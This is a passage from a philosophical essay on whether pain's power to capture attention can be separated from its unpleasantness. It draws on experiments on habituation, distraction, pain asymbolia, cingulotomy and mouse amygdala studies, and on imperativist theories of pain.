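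People's ratings of pain, by contrast, often fall within a single experiment or over a few days. *Habituation to pain*, a 2023 review of studies of healthy people, also shows how much this decline depends on expectation. In one study, some participants learned in advance that they would get used to the pain, and others that they would become more sensitive to it. Ratings fell in the first group and stayed the same in the second. In another, a nocebo suggestion (one that leads people to expect a bad effect) kept ratings from falling over several days, while the ratings of people who had not received it fell as usual.

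Someone may rate a shock as milder than before and still lose a fraction of a second to it, so the lower ratings are compatible with what Crombez and colleagues found in 1997. De Paepe and Crombez, however, measured interference directly. They expected it to fade less completely for pain than for touch, but it faded for both, with no detectable difference. They also looked for dishabituation, in which a different stimulus brings back the response to a familiar one, and found no evidence of it.

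So the claim that pain resists habituation is true of some responses and doubtful for others. The kind of pain may also matter. A volunteer who has had the same shock many times without harm has good reason to take it less seriously. De Paepe and Crombez suggest that such habituation may be useful because it lets people pursue goals they value despite pain. Hardy's results fit this idea, since the response returned when conditions became less safe or less predictable. Getting used to the pain of a worsening injury would be a more serious failure, but experimenters cannot ethically injure people to test whether this happens.

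### When something else matters more

Nesse and Schulkin noted that in severe danger, something more urgent can override pain. Rats, for example, become less sensitive to pain when they encounter a predator or a rival, an effect known as stress-induced analgesia.

In the best-known human case, the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher reported in 1956 that soldiers with extensive war wounds complained less of pain, and asked for less pain relief, than one would expect from their injuries. His explanation was that, to them, the wound meant they would get away from the fighting alive.

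Unlike the rat, which is still in danger, Beecher's soldier believes that the worst is over. His relief could reduce the pain or how much he minds it, and a count of complaints and requests for drugs doesn't show which. Neither case clearly involves ignoring a pain at full strength, because stress or relief may weaken the signal before it competes for attention.

Ordinary tasks can weaken pain's hold on attention, although Eccleston and Crombez think that pain loses that hold only in exceptional situations such as a threat to life. In a 2017 experiment, *Expectation violation and attention to pain jointly modulate neural gain*, volunteers received painful stimuli on their hands. They sometimes counted how often the pain moved from one hand to the other, and sometimes how often a cross on a screen changed colour. They counted about 94% of the colour changes correctly, nearly as many as the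 changes of hand, and rated the pain as less intense while counting colour changes.

Most of the evidence suggests that harder tasks don't distract people from pain more than easier ones, though they might be expected to leave less attention for it. According to Eccleston and Crombez, Hodes and colleagues (1990) asked people with a hand in painfully cold water to do either difficult arithmetic or a much easier task with numbers, and found no difference in their pain ratings or tolerance. McCaul and colleagues (1992) found no advantage for harder tasks in four experiments. *Effects of Executive Functions and Cognitive Variables in Experimentally Induced Acute Pain* (2024) reported pain ratings 28.6 points below baseline during an easy n-back task and 33.1 points below it during a harder one. Both tasks helped considerably, but the difference between them was not significant.

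A task's meaning to the person may matter more than its difficulty. In a 1989 experiment that Eccleston and Crombez describe, Stevens and colleagues asked students to imagine something pleasant or something that made them angry while pressure caused them pain. Those who imagined pleasant things tolerated the pressure better. Schrooten, van Damme and colleagues (2012), in *Nonpain goal pursuit inhibits attentional bias to pain*, found that pursuing another goal made people less inclined to attend to pain. We would expect this if attention selects what to act on, because an important goal competes more strongly with pain to guide what a person does.

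### What "unignorable" can mean

People usually cannot stop a sudden pain from interrupting them by deciding to ignore it. Volunteers in these experiments were told to ignore pain for no more than a few seconds at a time, and although they tried, it often slowed them. Pain is unignorable in this limited sense, but the volunteers still answered correctly on most trials, and on several tasks the pain had no measurable effect.

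Ignoring pain is different from disobeying it. A patient who sits still for a root canal disobeys the urge to escape but still notices the pain. People can resist acting on quite severe pain when they have a good enough reason, although this takes effort and they may do other things less well. They generally can't ignore pain altogether just by deciding to, and need something else, such as an absorbing task or a weakening of the pain signal within the body.

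Pain is probably harder to ignore than laboratory experiments suggest. Volunteers know that the experimenter will not injure them and that they can leave. The strongest shocks Van Ryckeghem and colleagues used lasted less than a third of a second, and the students had set the limit themselves. These experiments provide little evidence about the pain of a kidney stone or a deep burn, which may leave a person unable to think about anything else.

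To replace pain, a painless alarm would therefore need to be about as hard to disengage from as pain, in serious injuries as well as mild ones. It would not need to be impossible to ignore, and it should give way when the agent has something more urgent to do. Catching attention is the easier requirement, since even a faint, welcome signal can do it. Eccleston and Crombez begin their paper with William James's remark that nobody is likely to miss a lover's faint tap on the window.

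### Interruption without escape

Chronic pain keeps interrupting people who cannot escape it, however often they have tried. Eccleston and Crombez therefore propose redefining chronic pain as chronic interruption. In their view, attention is working normally when it keeps selecting pain so that the person will try to escape, even though escape is no longer possible.

In a 1994 study, Eccleston gave people with chronic pain a simple number task in which some of the information was misleading, and they did as well as people without pain. When he made the task harder, patients who reported intense pain did worse than both patients with mild pain and people without pain. Medication and mood did not explain the difference. Fear also seems to affect how much attention patients pay to pain, as it does with mild shocks in healthy people. Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues studied forty patients and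 concluded, in *Attention to chronic pain is dependent upon pain-related fear*, that the patients' attention to pain depended on how much they feared it.

Pain that never ends can also lead patients to pursue the wrong solution. Eccleston and Crombez suggest that they keep trying to remove the source of the pain, and come to see every difficulty in their lives as a pain problem. They may give up activities and company to avoid more pain, which leaves fewer things to compete with it for their attention. Eccleston and Crombez recommend that these patients accept that the pain will not go away and work on their disability and distress instead.

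Repeated breaks cause problems of their own. *Interrupted by pain*, by Gatzounis, Schrooten and colleagues, gives the example of someone who stops writing a manuscript and takes a walk to relieve a sore back. A writer who first notes their place will find it easier to resume, but one who is afraid of pain may stop at once and lose their place. The longer the walk, the more of the work they are likely to forget. Because pain often fades gradually, they may also not notice when it has eased enough for them to go back.

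Some pain clinics teach patients to take breaks at set times instead of waiting for pain to force them to stop, a technique called activity pacing. An alarm clock can then signal when to rest and when to start again, which is close to what Yossarian wanted from his doorbell. Gatzounis and colleagues expect planned breaks to disrupt people less, but they say it is still unclear whether pacing helps. An alarm also needs to do less than pain does, because it can only signal breaks already planned, and a patient who ignores it still has the pain as a second warning.

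## Whether attention capture and unpleasantness come apart

An alarm clock can remind a patient to rest without hurting them, but they can switch it off and carry on working. Pain is much harder to set aside. If pain holds attention because it is unpleasant, then a pain that stopped feeling bad should also stop interrupting people, and things that don't feel bad should rarely interrupt them for long. Cases where something captures attention without feeling bad, or feels bad without capturing attention, can help test this. The table gives an example of each combination.

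| | Feels bad | Doesn't feel bad |
|---|---|---|
| Captures attention | Ordinary pain | An erotic picture |
| Captures little attention | A slightly uncomfortable chair | A pinprick, to some people with brain damage |

### Pleasant interruptions

Psychologists have measured interruption by pleasant things in much the same way as interruption by pain. In a 2007 experiment, Steven Most and colleagues showed volunteers a rapid stream of pictures and asked which way one scene had been turned on its side. The volunteers often missed that scene if an erotic picture had come just before it. Earlier work had found the same effect with violent pictures, so an arousing picture apparently doesn't have to be unpleasant to take over attention.

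Rewards can make something with no appeal of its own capture attention. In 2011, Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis paid volunteers small sums for finding circles of certain colours. The volunteers then had to look for an unusual shape, and colour no longer earned them anything. They were still slower to find the shape when another item on the screen had a colour that used to pay well. This is encouraging for the design of painless alarms, because the colour kept distracting people who had good reason to ignore it.

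Both effects last only a fraction of a second, but an alarm also has to keep a person's attention. A song stuck in someone's head lasts longer. Martinez (2023), in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, points out that such a song can make it hard to concentrate on other things, whatever its words mean. The person may even like the song. But it would make a weak alarm, since people with a song in their heads can usually still cook dinner or follow a conversation.

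Desire can hold attention more firmly. According to elaborated intrusion theory, which the psychologists David Kavanagh, Jackie Andrade and Jon May proposed in 2005, a craving often begins with a spontaneous thought of something, such as a coffee. If the thought is rewarding, the person dwells on it and imagines the smell and taste, which takes up attention they need for other things. This is pleasant at first, but it also reminds them that they don't have a coffee, which can become frustrating. So a craving may well feel bad by the time it is hard to dismiss.

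A good film can hold someone's attention for two hours without frustrating them, but the viewer isn't trying to stop watching. If they needed to get back to work and couldn't take their eyes off the screen, they would probably begin to mind. So the evidence that something can capture attention without being unpleasant is strong when the capture is brief or welcome, but much weaker when people repeatedly try and fail to dismiss the signal.

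### The "pain matrix"

Much of the brain's response to pain may also be a response to salience. When people feel a brief pain, scans usually show activity in the same areas, including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers call these areas the pain matrix, and some have taken activity in them as a sign that a person is in pain, even when the person can't say so.

Sounds, flashes and touches that don't hurt can activate many of the same brain areas as pain does if they are salient enough. The neuroscientists Giandomenico Iannetti and André Mouraux have therefore argued that much of the activity in these areas during pain reflects how salient the stimulus is. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a recent review, likewise describes the activity as sensitive to novelty, expectation and attention, and notes that it doesn't always increase with the intensity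 of the pain.

Critics of the salience view objected that the supposedly painless stimuli might have hurt a little. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, answered them by scanning two people who cannot feel pain. Both have mutations that disable a sodium channel in the nerves that normally signal damage, but their sense of touch is intact. The experimenters pressed a tip 0.2 millimetres wide against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for a second each time, with about the force of a 47-gram weight. They did the same to four healthy people of similar age.

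The two groups rated the sensation as about equally intense, at 4.6 out of 10 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the healthy people. The healthy people all found it painful, with an average pain rating of 3.2, while the pain-free pair felt no pain. Both members of the pair still showed the usual activity in the pain matrix, and the experimenters found no significant difference between the groups, either across the whole matrix or in its main areas.

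The experiment included only six people, so it could have missed quite a large difference. Nobody had a task for the pinpricks to interrupt, so the experiment showed that the brain can respond in this way without pain, but not that painless pinpricks capture attention as well as painful ones. The response also doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from injury if they cannot feel pain, although a burn or a slow strain may not produce it in them at all.

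### Discomfort that hardly interrupts

Some things capture attention without feeling bad, and an unpleasant feeling doesn't always capture much attention. For example, someone reading may notice and dislike the discomfort of their chair but keep reading.

This is hard to turn into firm evidence. If the reader forgets the chair completely, it is doubtful that it still feels bad to him. A more useful case would be a reader who remains faintly aware of the discomfort but reads as well as before. Some pain experiments come close. For example, Attridge and colleagues' volunteers switched between tasks about as well in painful heat as without it. But they also found the heat intrusive, so it may have drawn their attention in a way that the tasks didn't measure.

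Eccleston's patients with mild chronic pain did as well on a hard task as people without pain, so they may be another case of unpleasantness that doesn't capture attention. Such results make it likely that people can work more or less undisturbed by weak unpleasantness. They don't show that anyone could ignore severe unpleasantness as easily, and the severe kind is the relevant one for an alarm about a serious injury.

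### Pain that doesn't bother people

Some people with brain damage, usually in or near the insula, react to painful stimuli with indifference or even amusement. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described this condition, pain asymbolia, in 1928. One patient in a later report said, "I feel it indeed; it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". Nikola Grahek made such cases well known among philosophers. According to Aydede's review of his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Grahek regarded asymbolia as the only clear-cut case of someone who feels pain without being "in pain".

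Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, describe the most careful of the clinical studies, which Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda published in 1988. The researchers tested how six patients responded to heat, pinpricks, heavy pressure and squeezed tendons, and also threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched much less than normal or not at all. None of them got angry, and some were remarkably cheerful.

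Three of the six also took part in a test of how much electric current they could bear. On average they first called the current painful at 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. Berthier and his colleagues did not consider this difference significant, but the gap between the current that first hurt and the current they could no longer tolerate was over 600% greater than in the healthy group. The three could apparently tell when a stimulus became painful but had little urge to stop it.

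Pain also seems to capture much less of asymbolics' attention. Martinez argues that this needs its own explanation. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, holds that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. That could explain why they do nothing about a pain, but people can find a signal distracting even when they don't care about it. Martinez compares such a signal to a flood of text messages about a stranger's stolen bicycle. A repeated pain ought to be at least as disruptive as a song stuck in one's head, yet asymbolics seem to ignore it without effort.

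Pain may still briefly catch the attention of patients with pain asymbolia. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients jerked a hand slightly, said that it hurt, smiled, and then held the hand out further toward the examiner. But the patient was being examined and had nothing else to attend to. An experimenter would have to give asymbolic patients a demanding task and measure whether pain slowed them down to find out how much it can still interrupt them. Berthier and his colleagues measured only how patients reacted to the pain itself.

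Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, notes that the patients are also indifferent to visual and verbal threats. A needle approaching the eye doesn't hurt, so the loss of pain's unpleasantness can't explain why they don't react to it. The brain damage may have disrupted their response to danger in general. If so, the unpleasantness and the interruption could have disappeared together without one depending on the other.

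### Whether asymbolics are in pain at all

Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all. When an examiner asked one of Schilder and Stengel's patients whether a prick on the hand had hurt, she said that it did, but that she didn't know what it really was, and that perhaps her heart hurt. Two of the ten patients in their 1931 study remembered that the examiners had inflicted pain but said they hadn't felt it. In Rubins and Friedman's 1948 study, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood.

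Many of the patients also had trouble with language, which makes their reports hard to interpret. Five of those ten recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Griffith and Kind conclude that the patients can tell normally painful stimuli from others, but that this doesn't show they feel pain.

Defenders of the usual interpretation can point out that some patients had no obvious trouble with language and did call their experiences painful. Brain damage often impairs neighbouring functions together, so it isn't surprising that aphasia and asymbolia co-occur. And if some patients never felt any pain, doctors may have misdiagnosed them with asymbolia. These replies make it reasonable to think that a few patients felt pain without minding it, but the evidence comes from very few people.

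For the question of interruption, the strength of the signal that reached the patients matters more than whether their experience should be called "pain". If the signal arrived at full strength, asymbolia suggests that a strong signal of bodily damage does little to hold the attention of people who don't find it unpleasant. If the patients' brain damage weakened the signal, they may have ignored it for the same reason anyone ignores a faint touch. The electrical test makes the first possibility a little more likely, because the patients noticed the current becoming painful at nearly the normal level, but this evidence comes from only three patients.

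### Morphine and cingulotomy

For a while after taking morphine, patients often say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Such cases are far more common than asymbolia. But morphine can also make people drowsy and reduce the strength of their pain, and either effect would help them ignore it. The patients' reports don't show which effect is responsible.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe, lasting pain by destroying a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain, an operation called cingulotomy. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (1999), in *Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy*, followed 18 patients whose chronic pain had not responded to other treatment. At least a year after the operation, their average pain rating had fallen from 8.6 to 6.8 out of 10, and none was free of pain. Their average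 rating of how much pain interfered with their lives had fallen further, from 9.5 to 4.3, and 61% said the pain bothered them less.

The disruption fell by more than half, while the pain's severity fell by only about a fifth. This is roughly what we would expect if unpleasantness gives pain much of its power to interrupt. However, the patients were judging how much pain affected things like work, recreation and family life. Someone who stopped dreading their pain might go out more and report much less interference, even if each pang distracted them as much as before.

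Cohen and his colleagues also compared the patients' attention with that of 20 people with chronic pain who had not had the operation. The two groups did about equally well on most tests, including those of language and memory. But the cingulotomy patients did worse on the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They also responded less consistently on a long test of sustained attention, produced fewer designs when asked to doodle, and made fewer unprompted remarks during an interview.

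These results make the relief from pain harder to interpret. If the operation makes patients slower to start actions, they may react less to pain because they react less to almost everything. The tests measured how well patients kept their attention on a task, not whether a new pain could interrupt it. Cohen and his colleagues mention an earlier finding that patients' orienting response (the brief turning of attention toward something new) did not habituate normally after cingulotomy. This suggests that new events can still catch these patients' attention and that the operation mainly affects what happens afterwards.

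Other studies of the operation found the same general pattern but differed on its severity. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Impairments of attention after cingulotomy* (1999), tested 12 patients before the operation and 3 and 12 months after it. The patients had early problems with attention and planning, but by 12 months they mainly had difficulty starting to respond without prompting. *Impact of bilateral anterior cingulotomy on neurocognitive function* reports on ten patients with cancer pain, six of whom got fair to good relief. In that group, focused attention declined soon after the operation, while most other abilities were unaffected. Ochsner and colleagues (2001) note that some studies found no deficits and that the deficits found in others usually improved within weeks or months.

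None of this is a clean test, because patients chose whether to have the operation, and both they and the examiners knew who had had it. Still, the same operation reduced how much pain bothered people and changed how they directed their attention. Cohen, Paul and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy*, found a more direct connection. Patients reported less tension and anger after the operation, and their tension was correlated with their performance on tests of attention and of starting to respond. The correlation can't show which affects the other, but it is some reason to think that the surgery's emotional and attentional effects are related.

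### Silencing the unpleasantness in mice

Researchers can target cells much more precisely in mice than surgeons can in people. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) studied the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain that helps mark events as good or bad. They attached miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and watched individual nerve cells respond to heat, cold and pinpricks. About 24% of the active cells belonged to a group that responded to these painful stimuli. Drinking sugar water activated a different but overlapping group.

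In another set of mice, the team then modified the cells that pinpricks had activated so that a drug could switch them off. With those cells off, the mice still detected painful stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made less effort to escape. The team also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Mice whose cells were still active soon learned to avoid both ends, whereas mice with silenced cells entered them more often and stayed longer. Silencing the cells didn't change the mice's anxiety in a maze or stop them from developing a taste for sugar water.

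This looks like good evidence that pain's unpleasantness and its hold on attention depend on the same cells. Without them, the mice kept the reflex, which briefly interrupts whatever they are doing, but lost the longer response. Corder and colleagues found something similar in mice with nerve injuries, which react to a light touch as if it were painful. After the injury, the part of the pain group that responded to light touch grew by 291%. Switching off cells that responded to light touch made the injured mice much less inclined to attend to the paw or escape, but the paw remained oversensitive.

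However, the researchers could only judge both attention and unpleasantness by what a mouse did with its paw. They showed only that silencing the cells reduces aversive behaviour in response to pain. They didn't give the mice another task, so they didn't measure whether pain had stopped distracting them. A mouse that has lost the urge to tend its paw might still be distracted by the pain.

Later work links these effects to opioids. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, a preprint first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, describes cells in the mouse anterior cingulate cortex that are active during spontaneous pain-related behaviour, and reports that morphine selectively changes their activity. This finding fits what patients on morphine say, and it involves the same region that surgeons damage in a cingulotomy. But like the amygdala experiments, the study relies on behaviour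 to tell how an animal feels.

At least one human case is hard to reconcile with the idea that these regions produce pain's unpleasantness. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone with severe damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides. The patient still suffered from pain, sometimes excessively, by every measure, including what they said and how they grimaced and pulled away. The regions may therefore regulate unpleasantness more than they create it. Or the patient's brain may have adapted to the damage, whereas the mice's brains had no time to adapt when a drug switched off their cells.

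### Alarms about mistakes

The brain also has alarms unrelated to injury. When someone doing the Stroop task sees the word "red" in green ink, the habit of reading the word conflicts with the instruction to name the ink colour. Many psychologists think the brain monitors for such conflicts and responds by increasing control over what the person does. An alarm like this seems to need no feeling, since a simple feedback loop can detect and correct a mismatch.

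Inzlicht, Bartholow and Hirsh (2015) argue in *Emotional foundations of cognitive control* that this alarm is nevertheless unpleasant in people. After seeing a conflicting word, people are quicker to identify negative words and more likely to judge neutral things as negative. Conflict also makes them frown slightly, and they tend to avoid tasks that involve a lot of it. Mistakes make people sweat more and startle more easily. An electrical signal, probably from the anterior cingulate cortex, appears within about a tenth of a second of a mistake and is stronger in people with anxiety disorders.

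Inzlicht and colleagues propose that the unpleasantness is not a by-product but makes the conflict stand out and gives the person the energy to resolve it. If they are right, even a minor internal alarm evolved to work by feeling bad, which would be surprising if painless interrupts could have evolved just as easily.

Their evidence is more convincing about behaviour than about feeling. A frown can be a sign of concentration, and people may avoid conflict because it takes effort. Volunteers report anxiety and frustration in these tasks, but they also make many mistakes and the tasks go on for some time, so the reports don't show that each conflict feels bad. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves describe the reaction to a minor conflict as a brief twinge. It is so faint that, like sitting in the uncomfortable chair, it may feel bad but hardly interrupt anyone.

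Even so, their theory may explain why it is hard to find a signal that holds people's attention against their will without bothering them. Any such signal conflicts with what the person is trying to do. A craving for coffee or an unusually gripping film is pleasant in itself, but it causes conflict once the person needs to work. An overriding alarm might therefore be somewhat unpleasant for a human even if the signal itself were neutral. But a burn feels far worse than a Stroop trial, and conflict alone gives no reason to expect an alarm to feel as bad as a burn.

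The theory also fits the effects of cingulotomy fairly well. If the anterior cingulate cortex helps to make both pain and conflict bother people, and being bothered helps to direct their attention, then damage to this region should leave patients less tense, less troubled by pain and worse at the Stroop task. Cohen and his colleagues found all three effects, and suggest that the region connects emotion with attention by adjusting the strength of emotional signals to suit the task. So pain may well capture attention and feel bad through partly the same mechanism, even though a coloured circle or an erotic picture can capture attention without feeling bad. This conclusion calls for caution, because researchers can easily mistake activity in the same area for the same experience, as the pain matrix shows.

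A better test would make a pain less unpleasant without making it weaker, then measure whether it still slowed people down on a task. Hypnosis might make this possible. Soland's *Pain Intensities* cites a 2013 study by Valentini and colleagues, which found that hypnotic suggestion may change how unpleasant a pain is independently of how strong it feels. If the pain slowed hypnotised volunteers less as it became less unpleasant, that would be good evidence that pain interrupts people partly by feeling bad. If it slowed them just as much, its unpleasantness would have to serve some other purpose, such as making them act on the warning once they had noticed it.

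## Whether a demand on attention is unpleasant by definition

Experiments on hypnosis or brain surgery could show how often unpleasantness and a hold on attention go together in people, but not that they must. For that, someone would have to derive the unpleasantness from the very idea of an unignorable signal. The derivation might go like this:

1. An unignorable signal takes an agent's attention against the agent's current aims.
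2. A state that does this, and moves the agent to end it, is aversive.
3. A conscious aversive state feels bad.

So a conscious unignorable signal feels bad.

Under the argument's definition, a state is aversive only if the agent is moved to end it, but an agent who can't ignore a signal won't necessarily be moved to end it. Defenders therefore need to add the premise that people whose attention is taken against their aims will try to get it back.

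The argument also depends on what "aversive" means. If it describes behaviour, the second premise is true by definition, but the third then has to justify an inference from behaviour to feeling. If "aversive" means that something feels bad, the third premise is trivial and the second assumes the conclusion.

Few philosophers would deny a looser connection. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) observes that people often want what they think will bring them pleasure, and that similar connections hold between pain and aversion. He adds that removing words like "often" and "typically" from such statements produces many bolder and more controversial claims. The definitional argument requires a connection that holds without exception.

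### Four test cases

Intense desire, itch, welcome news and air hunger (the urgent need to breathe that builds when people hold their breath) can all capture attention, but some are better tests of the premises than others.

| | Takes attention against current aims? | Moves the person to end it? | Feels bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air hunger | Yes | Yes, by breathing | Yes, often severely |
| Itch | Yes | Yes, by scratching | Usually, but often mildly |
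| Burning desire | Often | Only indirectly, by getting the thing desired | Partly |
| Welcome news | For a while | No | No |

Air hunger fits the argument best. A swimmer who dives underwater may soon be unable to think about anything except breathing, and the feeling is dreadful. But the body mostly adjusts its breathing without the person feeling anything, and air hunger appears only when those adjustments aren't enough.

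This fits the philosopher Tom Cochrane's theory in *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*. He uses "affect" for the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of an experience, and holds that a system for avoiding something bad produces unpleasant affect only when it is failing. For bodily damage, he predicts that the intensity of the affect is proportional to the damage detected multiplied by the strength of the response to it. If either is zero, the damage doesn't feel unpleasant. Success in getting something good produces pleasant affect, which also boosts attention. So on Cochrane's theory, air hunger feels bad because the swimmer is failing to get air, and it holds attention as a result.

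An itch also passes every test, but it can demand far more attention than you would expect from how bad it feels. A mosquito bite may keep a tired person awake for an hour without being close to agony. If demanding attention and feeling bad were the same thing, a sensation that demanded more attention should always feel worse.

Burning desire is a less clear case. A shopper who can't stop looking at a bar of chocolate is trying to get the chocolate, not to end the desire. Like a craving for coffee, the desire may be pleasant at first and frustrating later. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* adds that the desire can interrupt the shopper only because his brain has already estimated that having the chocolate would be good. So this interrupt depends on positive valence, even if frustration follows.

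Suppose a woman filling in a tax return hears that her brother, who has been missing in the mountains for two days, is safe. She tries to go back to the form but can't stop thinking about the news, which feels wonderful. This looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that every signal a person can't ignore feels bad.

A defender might reply that the news doesn't go against her aims, since she cares far more about her brother than about her taxes. But by that standard few warnings go against people's aims, since someone whose sleeve catches fire while she is reading also cares more about her arm than about her book.

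The defender could instead restrict the claim to warnings, which excludes good news. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Good news can make a strong demand on attention without being unpleasant, so the unpleasantness of a warning would have to come from something about danger.

### The danger, the signal and the interruption

A woman whose tax return is due at midnight may wish she could stop thinking about her brother for an hour. She dislikes being interrupted, which is easy to confuse with disliking a signal or a danger.

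Suppose a pianist hears a smoke alarm while practising. If she most wants the fire to go out, she might fetch an extinguisher. If she most wants the noise to stop, she might take out the battery, and if she most wants to finish the sonata, she might shut the door and carry on playing. The alarm has done its job if it makes her act against the fire, whether or not it makes her dislike the noise.

The phrase "moves the agent to end it" doesn't capture this difference. A bather who lifts her foot out of scalding water acts on the cause of her pain, whereas someone who takes a painkiller acts on the signal. Someone who puts on music to get back to work may mainly want to stop being interrupted.

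The difference matters even for Armstrong's account of painfulness, which seems to support the definitional argument. Bain calls it the desire view in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), and also attributes versions of it to Derek Parfit and several others. On this view, an unpleasant pain is a neutral sensation together with a desire for that sensation to stop immediately, so wanting the sensation to stop is part of its unpleasantness.

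But on the desire view, an experience is unpleasant only if the person wants it to end for its own sake. Bain points out that defenders of this view can accept that someone might want a pleasant but distracting experience to stop, because she wants this only as a means to ending the distraction. The woman with the tax return is in this position. So even on the desire view, a signal isn't unpleasant merely because people want it to stop interrupting them.

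Bain also considers a prankster who tells someone that she is about to cut the back of his neck, and then presses the edge of an ice cube against it. If he believes her, he may desperately want the sensation to stop. Bain suggests that defenders of the desire view can say the sensation would then be intensely unpleasant. If so, a painless signal could become unpleasant because the person feeling it took it as a sign of serious harm. But the victim surely wants above all to get away from what he thinks is a knife. If he learnt it was only ice, he would be relieved even if the sensation stayed the same.

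### From an urge to a feeling

Bain rejects the desire view, at least if a desire is only a disposition to act. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to switch on any radio that is off. The disposition may explain why he does it, but it doesn't make doing it seem reasonable to him, as expecting to enjoy listening would. An unpleasant pain, by contrast, gives the bather a reason to take her foot out of the water.

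The example also counts against the definitional argument's step from behaviour to feeling. The man reliably acts to end a radio's silence, but it doesn't follow that the silence feels bad to him. Even if the urge became too strong to ignore, the silence wouldn't have to hurt, though he might get tired of jumping up to switch on radios.

In *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, Corns draws on everyday cases and neuroscience to argue that a state can be unpleasant without motivating anyone, or motivating without being unpleasant. Corns also argues that a state can have both features without being painful.

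Cochrane offers some support for the definitional argument. It is fairly easy to imagine someone who sees red where others see green but sorts fruit by colour just as well as they do. It is much harder to imagine someone who screams and curls up into a ball, as people do in agony, while feeling intense joy. The feeling of pain seems to suit what pain does in a way that the look of red doesn't. But the definitional argument also has to rule out a creature that stops whatever it is doing to protect its leg and feels neither good nor bad about it. Such a creature is considerably easier to imagine, although that doesn't guarantee that it is possible.

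The definitional argument applies only to conscious states, because some states influence behaviour without being felt. Cochrane cites a 1992 experiment by Fischman and Foltin in which cocaine addicts could receive either cocaine or salt water through a drip. At very low doses, the addicts reported no difference between the two but still preferred the cocaine. Cochrane thinks an unfelt state like this has to be mild, because one that took priority over everything else would become conscious.

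Cochrane also suggests that a mind uses affect to decide which of its competing needs comes first. If so, that is a reason to expect an overriding alarm in an animal to have some affect. But this is a hypothesis about how minds work, so it supports the claim that such an alarm must feel bad in practice better than the claim that it must feel bad by definition. Cochrane allows that people can attend to things without any affect, as they may when they look calmly out of a window.

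### How strong a pain is and how bad it feels

A pain's demand on attention might still explain how strong it is. Two philosophers defended versions of this idea in 2026.

Peter Burgess (2026), in *Pains You Can't Ignore*, defines the intensity of a pain as the degree to which it demands involuntary attention. He explains this using global workspace theory, according to which many specialised processes in the brain run at once outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and planning to use it. A mild ache plausibly competes weakly for this workspace, while agony crowds out nearly everything else.

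Burgess holds that a pain's intensity lies in how it represents something, not in what it represents. Two people can report the same fire, one murmuring and the other shouting. Similarly, two toothaches could represent the same damage to the same tooth, with one much more insistent than the other.

Heat usually begins to hurt at about 108°F (42°C), and the sensation becomes much stronger at that point. A rise from 106°F to 108°F therefore feels like a bigger change than a rise from 104°F to 106°F, so the strength of the sensation doesn't simply reflect the temperature. To explain this, Soland proposes that the sensory intensity of a pain reflects how much attentional processing the brain gives to the nociceptive signal. This would also explain why distraction can weaken pain, since an absorbing task takes some of that processing away.

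The sudden rise might have a simpler explanation. The nerve fibres that respond to damaging heat start to fire at around this temperature, so the signal may become stronger before attention affects it.

The two accounts seem to disagree about a runner who keeps going with a blistered heel. Soland's view implies that keeping most of her attention on the race makes her pain less intense. On Burgess's definition, the pain stays just as intense if it demands her attention as strongly as before, even though she resists.

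Neither account explains why pain feels bad. Soland's view covers only sensory intensity, not unpleasantness. Burgess says his account has the advantage of being compatible with the major theories of pain's badness. If either is right, calling a signal unignorable describes how strong it is, and we need another theory to determine whether it is unpleasant.

Morales, in *Mental strength*, separates strength from badness even further. He argues that all conscious experiences share a single quantity that explains how intense they feel. A severe pain has a lot of it, but so do vivid mental images and striking sights that aren't unpleasant, so a large amount of it can't be enough to make an experience bad. Making an unpleasant experience stronger may well make it worse, but that's no reason to think that making a neutral one stronger would make it unpleasant.

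### Pain as a command

Imperativists think pains are commands. In *Imperativism* (2015), Klein gives their general form as "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" B is a part of the body, E is a type of action, and P is a ranking that accounts for the pain's intensity. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, is a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight.

Klein compares the ranking to Autovon, an American military telephone network on which urgent calls could cut off less urgent ones. A top-ranked command would be very close to a priority override.

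Klein explains unpleasantness by a further command, which Manolo Martínez describes in *Imperative Transparency* (2021) as a command not to have the mental state it is directed at. So Klein's theory seems to allow a protective command that has the highest priority but doesn't feel bad, because the further command is missing. If the theory is right, the definitional argument fails.

Martínez himself thinks that pain is unpleasant because of its command about the body, which is roughly that the person should see to it that some bodily damage doesn't exist. On this view, an experience that urgently commanded someone to deal with bodily damage would be unpleasant by nature. It would be unpleasant because of what the person has to do, not because it is a command or is hard to ignore. *Pain as Reasons* attributes commands to pleasant experiences too, including orgasms.

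Martínez is answering Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, who propose instead that an unpleasant experience contains a command for less of that experience. The third premise would then be true of any experience that contains such a command. But an alarm could command someone to protect her ankle without commanding her to silence the alarm, and on this theory that alarm wouldn't be unpleasant.

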